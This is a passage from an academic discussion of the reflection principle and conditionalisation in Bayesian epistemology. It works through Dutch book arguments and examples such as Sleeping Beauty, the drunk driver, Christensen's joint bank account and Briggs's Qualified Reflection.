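Philosophers disagree about whether any suitable list exists in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, giving her a drug in between that erases her memory of the first waking. She knows all this. The puzzle is what her credence in heads should be when she wakes without knowing what day it is.

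In the Sleeping Beauty problem, one side says that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes. On Sunday she was certain that she would wake up in this situation, so she has learned nothing that could count against heads. If there is a list of things she might learn, its only item is one she already gave credence 1, and conditioning on it changes nothing. The other side says 1/3, because there are three possible wakings that she cannot tell apart, and only one of them happens if the coin lands heads. This seems to violate reflection, since on Sunday she would be certain that her credence was about to fall from 1/2 to 1/3.

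Sleeping Beauty's evidence on waking is "I am awake now", and she will have it twice if the coin lands tails. An evidence partition, however, assumes one later time and one item to be learned by then. She also cannot buy a ticket on Sunday whose terms refer to "today" in the sense the word will have when she wakes. In *Bayesian Beauty*, Milano argues against the common view that the puzzle therefore falls outside the standard Bayesian framework. On Milano's representation of the problem, a credence of 1/3 in heads is compatible with both conditionalisation and reflection.

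In 2004 the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock used bets to analyse the problem and concluded that the answer is 1/3. The bookmaker must not know more than Beauty does, so he also sleeps through the experiment and takes the drug. He can offer her one bet on Sunday and another at each waking, but the waking bet must be the same each time. Suppose she values a $1 ticket on heads at 50 cents both on Sunday and on waking. On Sunday she sells him, for 75 cents, a ticket that pays $1.50 if the coin lands heads. At each waking she buys a $1 ticket on heads for 50 cents.

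| Coin | Sunday's ticket | Tickets bought on waking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −75 cents | +50 cents (one ticket) | −25 cents |
| Tails | +75 cents | −$1.00 (two tickets) | −25 cents |

If her waking price is h, buying one of these tickets at each waking gains her 1 − h after heads and costs her 2h after tails. Sunday's bet, which is fair at even odds, can offset both the gain and the loss only if they are equal, so 1 − h = 2h and h must be 1/3. At any higher price the bookmaker can guarantee a profit, and at any lower price he can do the same by reversing the trades.

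Bradley and Leitgeb objected that Sleeping Beauty's betting price need not match her credence when the number of bets depends on the outcome. If she knows that she will make a losing bet twice and a winning one only once, she has reason to demand better odds, even if she thinks heads and tails equally likely. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, find this objection unconvincing but have serious doubts of their own about Hitchcock's argument. They construct a different Dutch book to support a credence of 1/3 in heads, which they think avoids those doubts.

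The bookmaker can avoid betting twice if somebody tells both him and Beauty on Monday what day it is. Suppose Beauty wakes with a credence of 1/2 in heads and 1/4 in each of the two tails wakings. Conditioning on its being Monday would raise her credence in heads to (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3. If she sold a ticket on heads for 50 cents on Sunday, she will now pay 67 cents to buy it back. Had her credence in heads been 1/3 on waking, the news would have raised it to 1/2, and she would have lost nothing. A defender of 1/2 can avoid this loss by keeping her credence at 1/2 when she hears that it is Monday, but she then gives up conditionalising on news that she can state.

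## What the earlier commitment binds the later agent to do

The last step of the argument is the agent's own act on Saturday. Even if the evidence meets every condition and her Thursday prices satisfy P0(E|D) = q, she could still assign E a different probability on Saturday. Fuchs and Schack give an example in which a sensible person would do so.

### Four thousand photons

A physicist has built a complicated device that emits photons, but he has forgotten the angle at which he set a polarising filter inside it. To work out the angle without taking the device apart, he measures the polarisation of each photon in turn, writing 0 for horizontal and 1 for vertical.

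He is convinced that the device produces every photon in the same way, so he thinks the order of the results is irrelevant. His credences are like those of someone tossing a coin of unknown bias. Let x be the chance of a 0, which depends on the forgotten angle, and let q0(x) describe how likely he thinks each value of x. His credence in a particular string of n results with k zeros is then

P0(string) = ∫₀¹ q0(x) xᵏ (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dx.

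The formula depends on the number of zeros but not their positions, so he gives the same credence to any two strings with the same length and number of zeros.

The experimenter measures 4,000 photons and gets about 2,000 zeros. Conditioning on the string of results makes him nearly certain that x is close to 1/2, so he should bet at about even odds on the next result. Then he notices that his results are the first 4,000 binary digits of π, and he wonders whether a lab partner has played a joke on him. Let E be the proposition that the next result will match the 4,001st binary digit of π. Conditioning puts his credence in E near 1/2, but he wants to bet on E at 0.99.

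Fuchs and Schack find no incoherence in this. They treat coherence as a condition on the credences a person has at one time, including those about his own future credences. The physicist's prices were coherent before the experiment, even if he was then certain that he would condition on whatever string he saw. They can also be coherent afterwards, as Hacking's observation allows. He predicted his own behaviour wrongly, but he was at no point sure of a loss.

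Coherence does not require the agent to actually update. The derivation equates two credences that he has at the start, one about photons and one about himself, and neither gives him a reason later to make his prediction about himself come true. The word "commitment" can obscure this. If he had sold someone a ticket on E conditional on this string for 50 cents, he would still owe that person a dollar if E turned out to be true. But if he was merely willing to sell at 50 cents and nobody bought, he owes nothing, because his willingness reflected his opinion at the time and ends when he changes his mind.

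A defender of conditionalisation could reply that the physicist learned more than D, because he also had to notice the match with π. An agent who obeyed the rules of probability perfectly would have been certain all along that this string matches π, since that is a mathematical fact. On this view, the physicist's mistake was in his opening credences. If he thought all values of x equally likely, his credence in this string was below one in 10¹²⁰⁰. If he had given even a one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance that someone had rigged the device to produce π, conditioning would have made him almost certain of E. This diagnosis seems right, but it doesn't restore the rule, because a person who replaces his opening credences isn't conditioning on the ones he had.

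More ordinary changes of mind raise the same problem. *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) considers people who decide they misjudged how much a hypothesis would explain, or gave too much weight to how ad hoc another one was. Changing one's mind in this way isn't irrational, so departing from conditionalisation as a result can't be irrational either. The paper instead proposes a norm that applies to plans for updating.

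*What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019) adds a third version of the norm, about dispositions, to the versions about actual updating and about plans. The physicist violates the version about actual updating but may satisfy the one about plans. The version about dispositions is harder to apply to him, because he may have been disposed from the start to jump to 0.99 when he saw π, though he would never have predicted it.

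### Which credence to change

Even on Thursday, before any evidence arrives, an agent who finds a mismatch cannot learn from the argument how to correct it. Let E again be the proposition that the grey gelding wins, and D that it rains on Friday night. The agent's credence in D is 0.4 and her conditional credence P0(E|D) is 0.75, but she is certain that if it rains she will adopt a credence of 0.60 in E. The three trades would cost her 10.5 cents if it rains and 3 cents if it does not, whether the 0.75 or the 0.60 is at fault.

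She can change the plan, so that she expects to adopt 0.75 after rain.

She can instead lower today's price for the conditional ticket to $0.60. This requires at least one other change, because her price for a ticket on "rain and a win" is now 0.4 × $0.75 = $0.30. She could lower that price to $0.24, or keep it at $0.30 and raise her credence in rain from 0.4 to 0.5. Either change would make the ratio of that price to her credence in rain $0.60.

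Alternatively, she can stop being sure how she will respond, but a little doubt is not enough. The expectation form of reflection, applied to "E and D", requires the average of her possible responses to rain to be 0.75. She satisfies it if she thinks 0.60 and 0.90 equally likely. If she remains 90% sure of adopting 0.60, the average can be at most 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64. Her credence that she will adopt 0.60 must fall to 0.625 or less before any set of alternatives can restore coherence.

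Fuchs and Schack describe reflection as a tool that detects incoherence but does not prescribe a remedy. They allow for people who cannot remove the incoherence and can only avoid acting on it, as when someone hands over the car keys before starting to drink.

If the agent changes the plan or today's price, and then does as she expects, her Saturday credence will match the conditional credence she ended up with on Thursday. But Bayesians want her to move to 0.75, the conditional credence she started with. They therefore need the further premise that she should hold her present conditional credences fixed while deciding how to respond to evidence.

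The best argument for the premise is that she has to choose a plan now, using her current opinions, and by those opinions 0.60 is a worse forecast than 0.75. A story in van Fraassen's *Laws and Symmetry* illustrates both this argument and a way to resist it. Peter is about to toss a die of unknown bias. He considers ten hypotheses equally likely, on which the chance of an ace is 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. If the first four tosses are all aces, conditioning will give him a credence of 0.87 that the fifth will be an ace too. A Preacher persuades him to give extra credence to hypotheses that would explain the run well, which will raise that figure to 0.90.

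Peter then imagines that someone will ask him for his credence in a fifth ace after four aces and fine him by the square of its distance from the truth. By his present credences, the expected fine is 0.1131 if he announces 0.87 and 0.1140 if he announces 0.90, so he gives up the new rule. The Preacher returns and says that Peter did not convert thoroughly enough, because if he really accepted the rule, his conditional credence in a fifth ace given four would already be 0.90, and announcing 0.90 would minimise the expected fine.

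Peter converts again, and a friend sells him three tickets at prices based on his original credences. If the first four tosses are aces, the friend buys the first ticket back for $1,000, its fair price once Peter's credence in a fifth ace is 0.90. The last column of the table shows what the tickets would have cost if Peter had followed the Preacher's second piece of advice.

| Ticket | Price by Peter's original credences | Price if his conditional credence is already 0.90 |
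|---|---|---|
| $10,000 if the first four tosses are aces and the fifth is not | $325.05 | $253.33 |
| $1,300 if the first four tosses are not all aces | $970.67 | $970.67 |
| $300 if the first four tosses are aces | $76.00 | $76.00 |
| Total | $1,371.72 | $1,300.00 |

Peter receives $1,300 from these trades whatever happens, so at the original prices he loses $71.72. Van Fraassen concludes that adopting any rule of this kind makes a person incoherent. That is true of someone who adopts the rule but keeps his old prices. Someone who also changes his prices to fit the rule pays $1,300 for the same trades, so he breaks even, and he is coherent.

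One objection to the complete convert is that he has changed his conditional credences without learning anything. Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, finds it a little odd to think that people become coherent over time by revising their original credences so that a later change will count as conditioning. The revision is itself a change over time, and conditioning did not produce it. The objection is fair, but it assumes that credences should not change without evidence, which is close to what the argument was supposed to prove.

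The premise is more persuasive in some cases than in others. If the agent chose 0.60 on a whim, her conditional credence is the only considered opinion she has about the gelding on wet ground, so it should prevail. If she instead quoted $0.75 off-hand and arrived at 0.60 after an evening with the racing records, she would do better to correct the price.

### When the response affects the outcome

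Horowitz raises a different problem for choosing a plan by its expected results. In a variant of the pet shop example, the parent likes other people to be right and is uncannily good at choosing a pet that matches what you believe. If you believe the pet is the red salamander, the parent buys the red one, and if you believe it is the spotted one, the parent buys that. If you are neutral, the parent tosses a coin.

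If you learn that the pet is a salamander, it still seems rational to be about 50% confident that it is red. But a plan to become certain that it is red would make you perfectly accurate if you carried it out, whereas a plan to stay at 50% could not. So judging plans by the accuracy they would bring leads to a belief you have no evidence for. Horowitz concludes that conditionalisation needs a different defence, and cites a 2025 paper by Alexander Meehan and Snow Zhang, which argues on more complicated grounds that people should sometimes prefer not to conditionalise.

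Reflection does not help to choose between these plans, because both satisfy it. Your present credence in red is 1 given that you will be certain of red, and 0.5 given that you will be neutral. The premise about holding conditional credences fixed does not help either, because your credence in red given a salamander depends on which plan you are sure you will follow, and so is not settled until you have chosen one. Bets on horses and the weather avoid the problem, since your confidence does not affect the outcome.

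### Starting from the later credences

It is sometimes natural to set today's credence by tomorrow's. Fuchs and Schack give an example from quantum mechanics. As QBists, they treat a quantum state as a compact statement of an agent's credences about measurement results. Suppose an agent is certain that a photon would pass a diagonal filter if she tested it now, but she intends to measure whether it is horizontally or vertically polarised before trying the filter. It is natural for her to set today's credence that the photon will pass by the credence she will have after the first measurement.

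She thinks the two results of the first measurement equally likely. The quantum rules for updating also tell her that after either one, her credence that the photon will pass the diagonal filter should be 1/2. The expectation form of reflection gives

P0(pass) = 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2.

If she were going to skip the first measurement, her credence would be 1. Fuchs and Schack derive the general version by averaging over every possible first result. For a standard measurement, the average corresponds to the state

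ρ0′ = Σ Πi ρ0 Πi,

where ρ0 is her present state for the system and each Πi is the mathematical operator that represents one possible result.

Physicists call ρ0′ a "decohered" state. H. Dieter Zeh, Wojciech Zurek and others describe decoherence as a physical process in which the measured system and the apparatus interact with their surroundings before one result is selected. Fuchs and Schack think this order is backwards. For them, ρ0′ is the state the agent uses before either measurement to bet on the second, and she can write it down only because she has already considered what she might believe after the first. DeBrota and colleagues extend this use of reflection to quantum dynamics in general.

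Ulrich Mohrhoff was not convinced, and *Letters for Andrei* (2021) includes his complaint that decoherence remains tied to a measurement by the environment, which happens before the measurement whose results the agent is betting on. That dispute concerns what the formula describes, and both sides would put the chance of passing at 1/2. The calculation is a sound use of reflection because the agent took both later credences from a theory she already accepts and had no independent opinion about the second result. The Preacher's advice looks suspicious because Peter did have such an opinion.

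### An agent with no plan

Now suppose the agent thinks the gelding is 75% likely to win if it rains, but has no plan for Saturday and will decide then what to believe if it has rained. According to van Fraassen's objection to Lewis's betting strategy, she is not vulnerable to the Dutch book.

Van Fraassen thinks that someone who weighs new evidence afresh when it arrives needs no rule to justify doing so. He borrows a contrast from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes between Prussian law, under which everything is forbidden unless explicitly permitted, and English law, under which everything is permitted unless explicitly forbidden. Van Fraassen prefers the English conception for reason. On his view, it is rational to believe whatever one is not rationally compelled to disbelieve, and any change of opinion is rational if it stays within those bounds.

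Even without a plan, however, she can have credences about what she will think, and these limit her freedom. Suppose she knows from experience that she tends to lose heart in wet weather, so her expected credence in a win after rain is 0.65. By her Thursday credences, a contract that pays Saturday's price for a ticket on "rain and a win" is then worth 0.4 × 65 = 26 cents, but she prices the ticket itself at 30 cents. The bookmaker can take the 4-cent difference with the same trades that enforce the expectation form of reflection.

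An agent who has no plan but has precise credences about her own future credences must therefore expect to conditionalise on average. She avoids this constraint only if her opinions about her future credences are vague or she has no such opinions. Van Fraassen's range principle allows for vague opinions, so he can accept such an agent as coherent.

Lewis replies that an agent who can't say how experience would change her beliefs is irrational, though not in the way a Dutch book reveals. This is somewhat plausible when the evidence is as simple as rain. The agent already has an opinion about how the gelding runs on wet ground, and if she can't say what she would think after learning that the ground is wet, we may wonder what having that opinion means. Lewis's reply is less plausible for a juror, who can't list in advance everything a witness might say, let alone assign a verdict to each possibility.

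The betting argument cannot settle the disagreement. Skyrms says that Lewis's proof belongs to "a very special epistemic model", in which the agent posts her prices and publishes a rule that covers every possible observation. The proof shows which rule she should publish, but not that every agent must have one. Skyrms agrees with Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher that conditioning is not the only coherent way to change one's credences.

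Newly discovered hypotheses are the hardest case for anyone who demands a complete plan. Suppose that on Friday the agent learns of a hoof infection that spreads on wet ground. On Thursday she had no credence about this infection, so she had no conditional credence for a win given rain and infection. She has to shift some credence to the new possibility from those she had already considered, and conditionalisation does not determine how much. Lewis can set such cases apart because he has in mind an ideally rational agent, who would have overlooked nothing. By that standard, an agent who takes up a new hypothesis is correcting an earlier shortcoming, as the physicist was when he first took seriously the idea that his data might come from π.

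Under this defence, the rule applies only to people who have already thought of every hypothesis, so it gives no direct guidance to anyone else. It may still be good advice for routine learning, where the agent had considered all the relevant possibilities and one of them has come true.

### Keeping to it

Suppose the agent did have a plan, and it matched her conditional credence of 0.75. It rained, she learned nothing else, and on Saturday she is inclined towards 0.60. What reason does she have to keep to 0.75?

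In *Belief and the Will*, van Fraassen compares stating a credence to making a promise. Someone who says "I promise to be there" commits herself to something and doesn't merely describe her state of mind. In his view, known as voluntarism, someone who says that rain seems 90% likely also commits herself to standing behind that opinion.

In his 1995 paper, van Fraassen supports this with a puzzle from G. E. Moore. The sentence "It is raining and I do not believe that it is raining" might well be true of someone, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. If "I do not believe" only reported a fact about the speaker, as "she does not believe" does, it would be hard to see what is wrong with the assertion. The problem is easier to explain if the speaker expresses an opinion in the first half of the sentence and disowns it in the second.

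Van Fraassen applies the same idea to the future. If a colleague asked whether you will pocket money from the departmental cookie fund, you would be offended, and if you answered at all you would say no. The question is about your integrity, so you would not estimate the probability from the past behaviour of people like you. He thinks that a question about how you will revise your opinions is also, in the first instance, about your integrity, and that your first answer should express a commitment to follow only policies you can endorse.

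Even if this is right, it does not bind the agent to 0.75. She has committed to changing her mind only in ways she can stand behind, and the physicist who jumps to 0.99 can stand behind that jump. Van Fraassen would not object, since he denies that rationality requires a policy of always conditionalising. The comparison with promising is also awkward, because the person who receives a promise can release the one who made it. If the agent's promise is to herself, she can presumably release herself whenever she likes.

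Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock criticised voluntarism in their 1994 article *Reflections on Reflection*. They argue that people who take a statement of credence to be a plain self-description can make sense of the reflection principle, and that voluntarism is not especially well suited to doing so. The betting argument seems to support their first claim, because the bookmaker's profit depends on which prices the agent accepts and what she thinks her later prices will be, not on whether she regards her prices as commitments or as facts about herself.

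A more radical view is that she has no reason of this kind. Defenders of time-slice rationality, such as Brian Hedden, hold that what a person ought to believe depends only on her situation at the time. Her past credences matter only as evidence, as a well-informed friend's would. If the agent inclines towards 0.60 on Saturday when her present evidence supports 0.75, then on this view her mistake is to misjudge the evidence about the horse, not to abandon Thursday's commitment. This view faces a difficulty if the same evidence can support more than one credence. She could then switch between 0.60 and 0.75 every hour without learning anything, and no rule about her credences at a single time would count against it.

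Horowitz, who prefers dispositions to plans, compares two people, Connie and Donnie. Both are confident that the pet is green given that it is a lizard. Connie is disposed to become confident that it is green if she learns that it is a lizard, while Donnie is disposed to become confident that it is blue. Connie's disposition is better because it leads to a belief that is accurate by her own lights, given what she has learned. We can judge this without asking whether she would choose the disposition in advance, so the trouble with the obliging parent does not arise. We also don't need a separate norm of following through, because having the disposition already means she would respond that way.

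"By her own lights" refers to the conditional credence the agent had before the evidence came in. Donnie has no answer to the criticism because he still accepts that lizards in this shop are green, whereas the physicist can answer that he no longer accepts the credences he started with.

The agent who planned on 0.75 is in Donnie's position if she can find nothing wrong with her Thursday opinion about wet ground. She foresaw the rain and has already considered what it would mean, so she has no reason to reconsider it, and she may make a mistake if she does. This gives her a modest reason to keep to 0.75, but she would lose that reason if she remembered on Saturday that the gelding's best result on wet ground was against a weak field.

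## When an agent should not trust her future credences

The reflection principle requires an agent on Thursday to treat whatever credence she will have on Saturday as the right price for a bet. This is much more deference than she owes on Saturday to her Thursday opinion, which she may have only a modest reason to respect. The principle is easy to accept if she will spend the time in between reading barometers, and harder to accept if she will spend it drinking.

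Fuchs and Schack discuss an example from David Christensen. Suppose a woman knows that she will get drunk this evening and drive home. Let E be the proposition that she causes an accident while driving home. Sober, she gives E a credence of 0.01, but she is certain that once she is drunk her credence will be one in a million. Reflection requires her to adopt that lower credence now. This looks like bad advice, because she will learn nothing about the road or her driving by getting drunk. Yet if she keeps her credence at 0.01, a bookmaker can exploit her. In the afternoon she will pay $100 for a ticket that pays $10,000 if E is true, and in the bar she will sell it back for one cent.

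Maher calls it a desperate move to defend reflection by saying that the drunk woman is a different person. If the sober woman were sure of this, she would give no credence to the proposition that she herself will come to think the drive safe, and reflection would not apply. But nobody, Maher says, is certain that ten drinks would end her existence. Saying that a rational person would not drink so much does not help either, because the drinking may not be voluntary.

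According to van Fraassen, most of his critics' examples resemble the story of Ulysses, who knows that he will make a catastrophic decision as soon as he hears the Sirens. To make this a case about credences, suppose the song will convince him that the rocks are harmless. It would be foolish for him to believe this now just because he will believe it later.

Forgetting is a more ordinary reason for an agent not to trust her future credences. In William Talbott's example, which Briggs retells, you are eating spaghetti for dinner. You know that you will eventually forget this meal and remember only that you eat spaghetti one evening in ten, so your credence that you ate it tonight will then be 0.1. Reflection requires your credence to be 0.1 now, even though you can see the spaghetti in front of you. Conditionalising never lowers a credence of 1, so an agent who expects to forget something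 she is certain of also expects to violate conditionalisation.

Reflection can fail even if your memory stays intact. In a story by Frank Arntzenius, monks toss a fair coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-la by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the journey with memories of the mountains. The coin lands heads, which means the mountains, and as you walk through them you are certain of your route. But when you arrive, your credence that you came by the mountains will be 1/2, because you would have the same memories either way. You should not adopt that credence now, even though nobody will have tampered with your mind.

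When an agent forgets something, she should trust her earlier credence. Spohn (2023) therefore limits reflection to changes that the agent considers favourable, such as learning, and proposes a backward-looking principle for unfavourable ones. For a single proposition E, the principle is Pτ(E | P0(E) = p) = p. For example, if you forget what you ate and later discover that you were certain at the time that it was spaghetti, you should become certain of that again. The two principles cannot both govern the same change, since the agent would have to set each credence by the other.

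### A joint bank account

The counterexamples suggest that something is wrong with the betting argument for reflection, and Christensen offered a diagnosis in 1991. In a passage that Easwaran and Stern quote in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, he imagines shopping with his wife. His credence in rain is 25% and hers is 50%. While they are apart, a bookmaker offers each of them a bet that is fair by that person's credence.

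| Weather | Husband's bet | Wife's bet | Joint account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | −$3 | +$2 | −$1 |
| No rain | +$1 | −$2 | −$1 |

The couple lose a dollar whatever the weather, just as one person does when her prices on two days fail to match. The analogue of reflection for couples, which Christensen calls solidarity, is

Ph(E | Pw(E) = q) = q,

where Ph and Pw are the husband's and the wife's credences. Christensen thinks it absurd to require this of every husband. Two people can reasonably disagree about the weather, even if they share a bank account. He concludes that a guaranteed loss on bets made by two people, or by one person at two times, does not show that anyone's beliefs are at fault.

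Fuchs and Schack reply that he mistakes the role of coherence arguments. For them, reflection only detects incoherence, so it does not require the drinker to adopt her drunken opinion. She might decide not to drink, which would reduce her credence in Q to zero and restore coherence. She could also give her car keys to a friend. Fuchs and Schack concede that her credences would then remain incoherent, but she could no longer act on them. Ulysses likewise had himself chained to the mast, while his men achieved coherence by plugging their ears. Either member of the married couple might give way, or they might debate the matter and compromise. Fuchs and Schack accept solidarity as an ideal for people with a common account.

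This answers the complaint that reflection gives bad advice, but not Christensen's objection that there need be nothing wrong with the couple's opinions. Suppose they discuss at length whether it will rain and still disagree. They can protect their shared account without changing their credences by agreeing that only one of them will bet. If they open separate accounts, they no longer have even a financial reason to agree. The need for coherence therefore seems to come from the shared money rather than from anything about rain.

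Easwaran and Stern accept a version of this conclusion. They think coherence arguments apply to any group of people, or of one person's selves at different times, that shares something of value and can coordinate its actions. One person's earlier and later selves usually meet both conditions and two strangers usually meet neither, but there are exceptions in both cases. On this view, a couple who place bets from one account may have good reason to agree. The sober woman and the drunk one also share an account, but they can hardly coordinate, so the sober one can only take away the keys.

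Briggs objects to treating a person's successive selves like strangers, because inference and planning require those selves to cohere more than strangers do. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden argues instead that, for judging rationality, the relation between one person's selves at two times is not importantly different from the relation between two people. This thesis conflicts with both conditionalisation and reflection, so anyone who hopes to save conditionalisation by abandoning reflection cannot accept it.

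A harder case for Fuchs and Schack is one in which the agent only suspects that her judgement will fail. Mahtani adjusts the spaghetti example in this way in *Diachronic Dutch Books*, and the drinker example can be changed similarly. Suppose the woman plans to drink lemonade but thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will spike it. As before, if it is spiked she will put the risk of an accident at one in a million, though she now thinks the risk would be 0.01. The bookmaker's three trades, scaled up to a $10,000 ticket, cost her about $55 if someone spikes her drink and about $5 if nobody does. Suppose nobody does, and she stays sober and reasons perfectly all evening. By Fuchs and Schack's definition she was still incoherent all afternoon, and she could have avoided this only by becoming unreasonably sure that nobody would spike her lemonade or by changing a sensible opinion about drunk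 driving. They can keep their definition, but incoherence in this sense is not always a fault in a person's beliefs.

### Foreseeing a change and bringing it about

Maher, who denies that rationality requires reflection, shows what would follow if it did. A bookmaker will let you bet on either side of a coin toss. You win $1 if you are right and lose $2 if you are wrong, so with a credence of 1/2 in heads you should decline. Someone then offers you a harmless, free drug that will make you certain of heads or certain of tails, and you think these effects equally likely. If you satisfied reflection, you would now be sure that the coin will land heads if the drug makes you sure of heads, and likewise for tails. You would therefore expect to win $1 by taking the drug and betting on whatever it made you believe. But if you think the drug has nothing to do with the coin, you should expect to lose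 50 cents on average by doing this.

You violate reflection here, and rightly. What would be irrational is to take the drug. Maher generalises this in a theorem that compares two acts, one of which can change your credences only in ways that satisfy reflection, while the other may change them in ways that violate it. The first act has at least as high an expected value as the second if four further conditions hold:

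- The acts matter to you only through their effect on your later choices.
- You would learn everything from the first act that you would learn from the second.
- Neither act affects the facts on which the later choices depend.
- Neither act is evidence for anything that it has no tendency to cause.

The conditions matter because it can be rational to bring about a change that violates reflection. In one of Maher's examples, a superior being gives eternal bliss to everyone who is certain that pigs can fly, and a drug will make you certain of it. In another, you are 90% confident that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a coin will land, but if you talk to him, he will persuade you completely. You violate reflection because your present credence in heads, given that he will convince you of heads, is below 1 (Maher puts it at 0.9). Talking to him is still worthwhile because you would expect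 to gain 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 from the bet. You can't get his information without also becoming overconfident, so the condition about learning fails.

This seems a better account of the drinker than the one in Fuchs and Schack. She is right to predict her later opinion and right to discount it, but we can criticise her decision to drink when she means to drive. The advice to hand over her keys is sensible whether or not there is any fault in her afternoon credences.

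Maher also rejects van Fraassen's argument from integrity. Van Fraassen compared violating reflection to admitting that you might promise to marry someone and then not do it. Maher instead compares it to saying now that you would be foolish to decide to marry that person, which you can say without suggesting that you would ever break your word.

### Why someone who conditionalises can trust herself

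In the clearest counterexamples to the reflection principle, the agent expects to respond badly to her evidence or to lose some of it. If she is certain that neither will happen, reflection follows from the ordinary rules for credences at one time.

Let D1, D2 and so on form an evidence partition. The agent is certain that she will learn the true item and condition on it, and she knows her present conditional credences. So for each Di, she is certain that if Di is true, her future credence in E will be P0(E|Di). Let Q again be the proposition that Pτ(E) = q. She is then certain that Q is true exactly when the true Di satisfies P0(E|Di) = q.

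To find P0(E and Q), we add up P0(E|Di) × P0(Di) over those items. Since P0(E|Di) is q for each of them, the sum is q times their total credence, which is P0(Q):

P0(E and Q) = q × P0(Q).

If P0(Q) is positive, dividing by it gives P0(E|Q) = q.

Suppose a barometer has four possible readings. An agent gives credence 0.2 to a middling reading and 0.1 to an unsteady one, and conditionalising on either would bring her credence in rain to 0.5. The other two readings would lead her to different credences. Let Q be the proposition that her later credence in rain will be 0.5. Her credence in Q is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and her credence in both rain and Q is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15. Her credence in rain given Q is therefore 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5, as reflection requires. Deriving conditionalisation from reflection about rain alone required each reading to lead to a different credence. Deriving reflection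 from conditionalisation does not, because her credence in rain given Q is an average of her credences in rain given the two readings, and both are 0.5.

Molinari (2024), in *Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences*, notes that the result also holds for whole credence functions. This is because the agent is certain of a reading after conditioning on it, so each reading leads to a different function. If she knows her whole future function, she also knows which reading she saw.

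The agent must be certain that she will conditionalise; actually doing so is not enough. The woman with the lemonade conditionalises all evening, but in the afternoon she was not sure that she would, so she violated reflection. Briggs reports that Jonathan Weisberg found a related mistake in van Fraassen's argument from conditionalisation to reflection, which confuses the opinions a person might actually come to have with those she thinks she might come to have.

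### The charge of circularity

The proof shows why reflection is attractive in ordinary cases, but it also threatens the argument for conditionalisation, which takes reflection as a premise. If reflection is credible only for an agent who is certain that she will condition on true evidence, the argument assumes its conclusion.

The derivation would then achieve little, as the three-reading barometer example illustrates. The agent is certain that a low reading would bring her credence in rain to 0.9, and she infers from reflection that P0(E|D) = 0.9. But if she accepts reflection only because she is certain that she will conditionalise, she must already have used P0(E|D) to arrive at 0.9.

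One way out is to restrict reflection without mentioning conditionalisation. Huttegger notes that many writers limit it to situations in which the agent gains information. Maher thinks that no such restriction can work. If we restrict the principle by the cause of the change, for example by allowing testimony and excluding drugs, there are still counterexamples, since Persi might have no idea how the coin will land and talk you into certainty anyway. Conversely, a drug-induced change could satisfy reflection if you believed that a benevolent genie would make the coin land the way the drug makes you expect. If we instead restrict the principle to changes that you regard as learning, Maher thinks it becomes empty, because regarding a change as learning is the same thing as satisfying reflection about it.

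That dilemma leaves out a possibility if a person can have independent grounds for trusting her later judgement. Spohn lets the agent decide which changes are favourable, and holds that reflection applies to them whatever the correct rule of learning may be. Just as people trust a good doctor's opinion without knowing how she reaches it, the agent might trust her Saturday opinion because she will have slept well and seen the barometer, even if she has no view about rules for updating. Reflection is then a substantive premise. If she had no settled opinion about what a low reading means, but knew that on Saturday she would respond to one with a credence of 0.9, she could reasonably set her conditional credence at 0.9 today.

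But suppose she already has a firm conditional credence of 0.7. Learning that she would respond with 0.9 gives her a reason to doubt either the 0.7 or her judgement on Saturday. If she defers to her Saturday judgement, she changes her conditional credence to fit her future response, whereas Bayesians wanted the response to fit the conditional credence. If she sticks to 0.7, she no longer trusts her future response, so she loses her reason to follow reflection. Trusting that response on independent grounds avoids the circularity, but it gives her no reason to prefer the credence she started with.

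A better reply to the charge is to give up the claim that reflection is more secure than conditionalisation. Suppose the agent is certain that she will learn exactly the true item in a partition, become certain of it, and know her own credences. Suppose also that she is certain which credences she would adopt in response to each item. The earlier proof about whole credence functions shows that if she satisfies reflection, those responses must be the ones conditionalisation requires. The new proof shows the converse, so for this agent, satisfying reflection about every proposition is equivalent to being certain that she will conditionalise.

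Proving that reflection and conditionalisation are equivalent is not circular. The equivalence does constrain an agent, who cannot trust her clear-headed future self on every question while planning to update other than by conditionalising. (Spohn cites a more general result by Matthias Hild, that reflection is equivalent to "auto-epistemic" conditionalisation, which can differ from the simple kind.) But a reason to doubt one principle is then also a reason to doubt the other, and the equivalence gives Hedden, who rejects both, no reason to accept either.

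The two principles are also linked in a limited sense, since the drinker violates reflection and expects to violate conditionalisation. But it may still be true that she *ought* to conditionalise this evening, just as someone who expects to break a promise may still be bound by it. It does not follow that she ought to satisfy reflection this afternoon, since that would require her either to ignore what she knows about alcohol or to adopt her drunken opinion early.

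### Making allowance for error

Briggs restricts the reflection principle accordingly. Qualified Reflection requires P0(E|Q) = q only if the agent is certain that she will keep her present credences in E conditional on each possible piece of evidence, and that any evidence she becomes certain of will be true. Briggs derives it by much the same calculation as above, also assuming that the evidence forms a partition and that the agent knows her own conditional credences. Briggs further assumes that agents can reasonably be certain that conditionalisation is the right way to update. Qualified Reflection therefore cannot provide independent support for conditionalisation, though Briggs does not use it for that purpose.

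Most of the counterexamples fail one of the provisos, but Briggs accepts a surprising result in one case. A scientist at a small-town university believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most scientists in her position justifiably come to doubt their discoveries within three months. Briggs argues that if she expects accurate evidence and a rational response to it, she should lower her credence today rather than wait for the contrary evidence. This seems right, because the record of similar discoveries is already evidence about hers.

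Few people are certain that they will always conditionalise on true evidence, so Briggs adds a principle for everyone else. For each piece of evidence that might accompany Q, take the amount by which q exceeds the credence that this evidence and Q would together support by the agent's present lights. Average these amounts, weighted by how likely she thinks each piece of evidence is given Q, and call the result δ. Distorted Reflection is then

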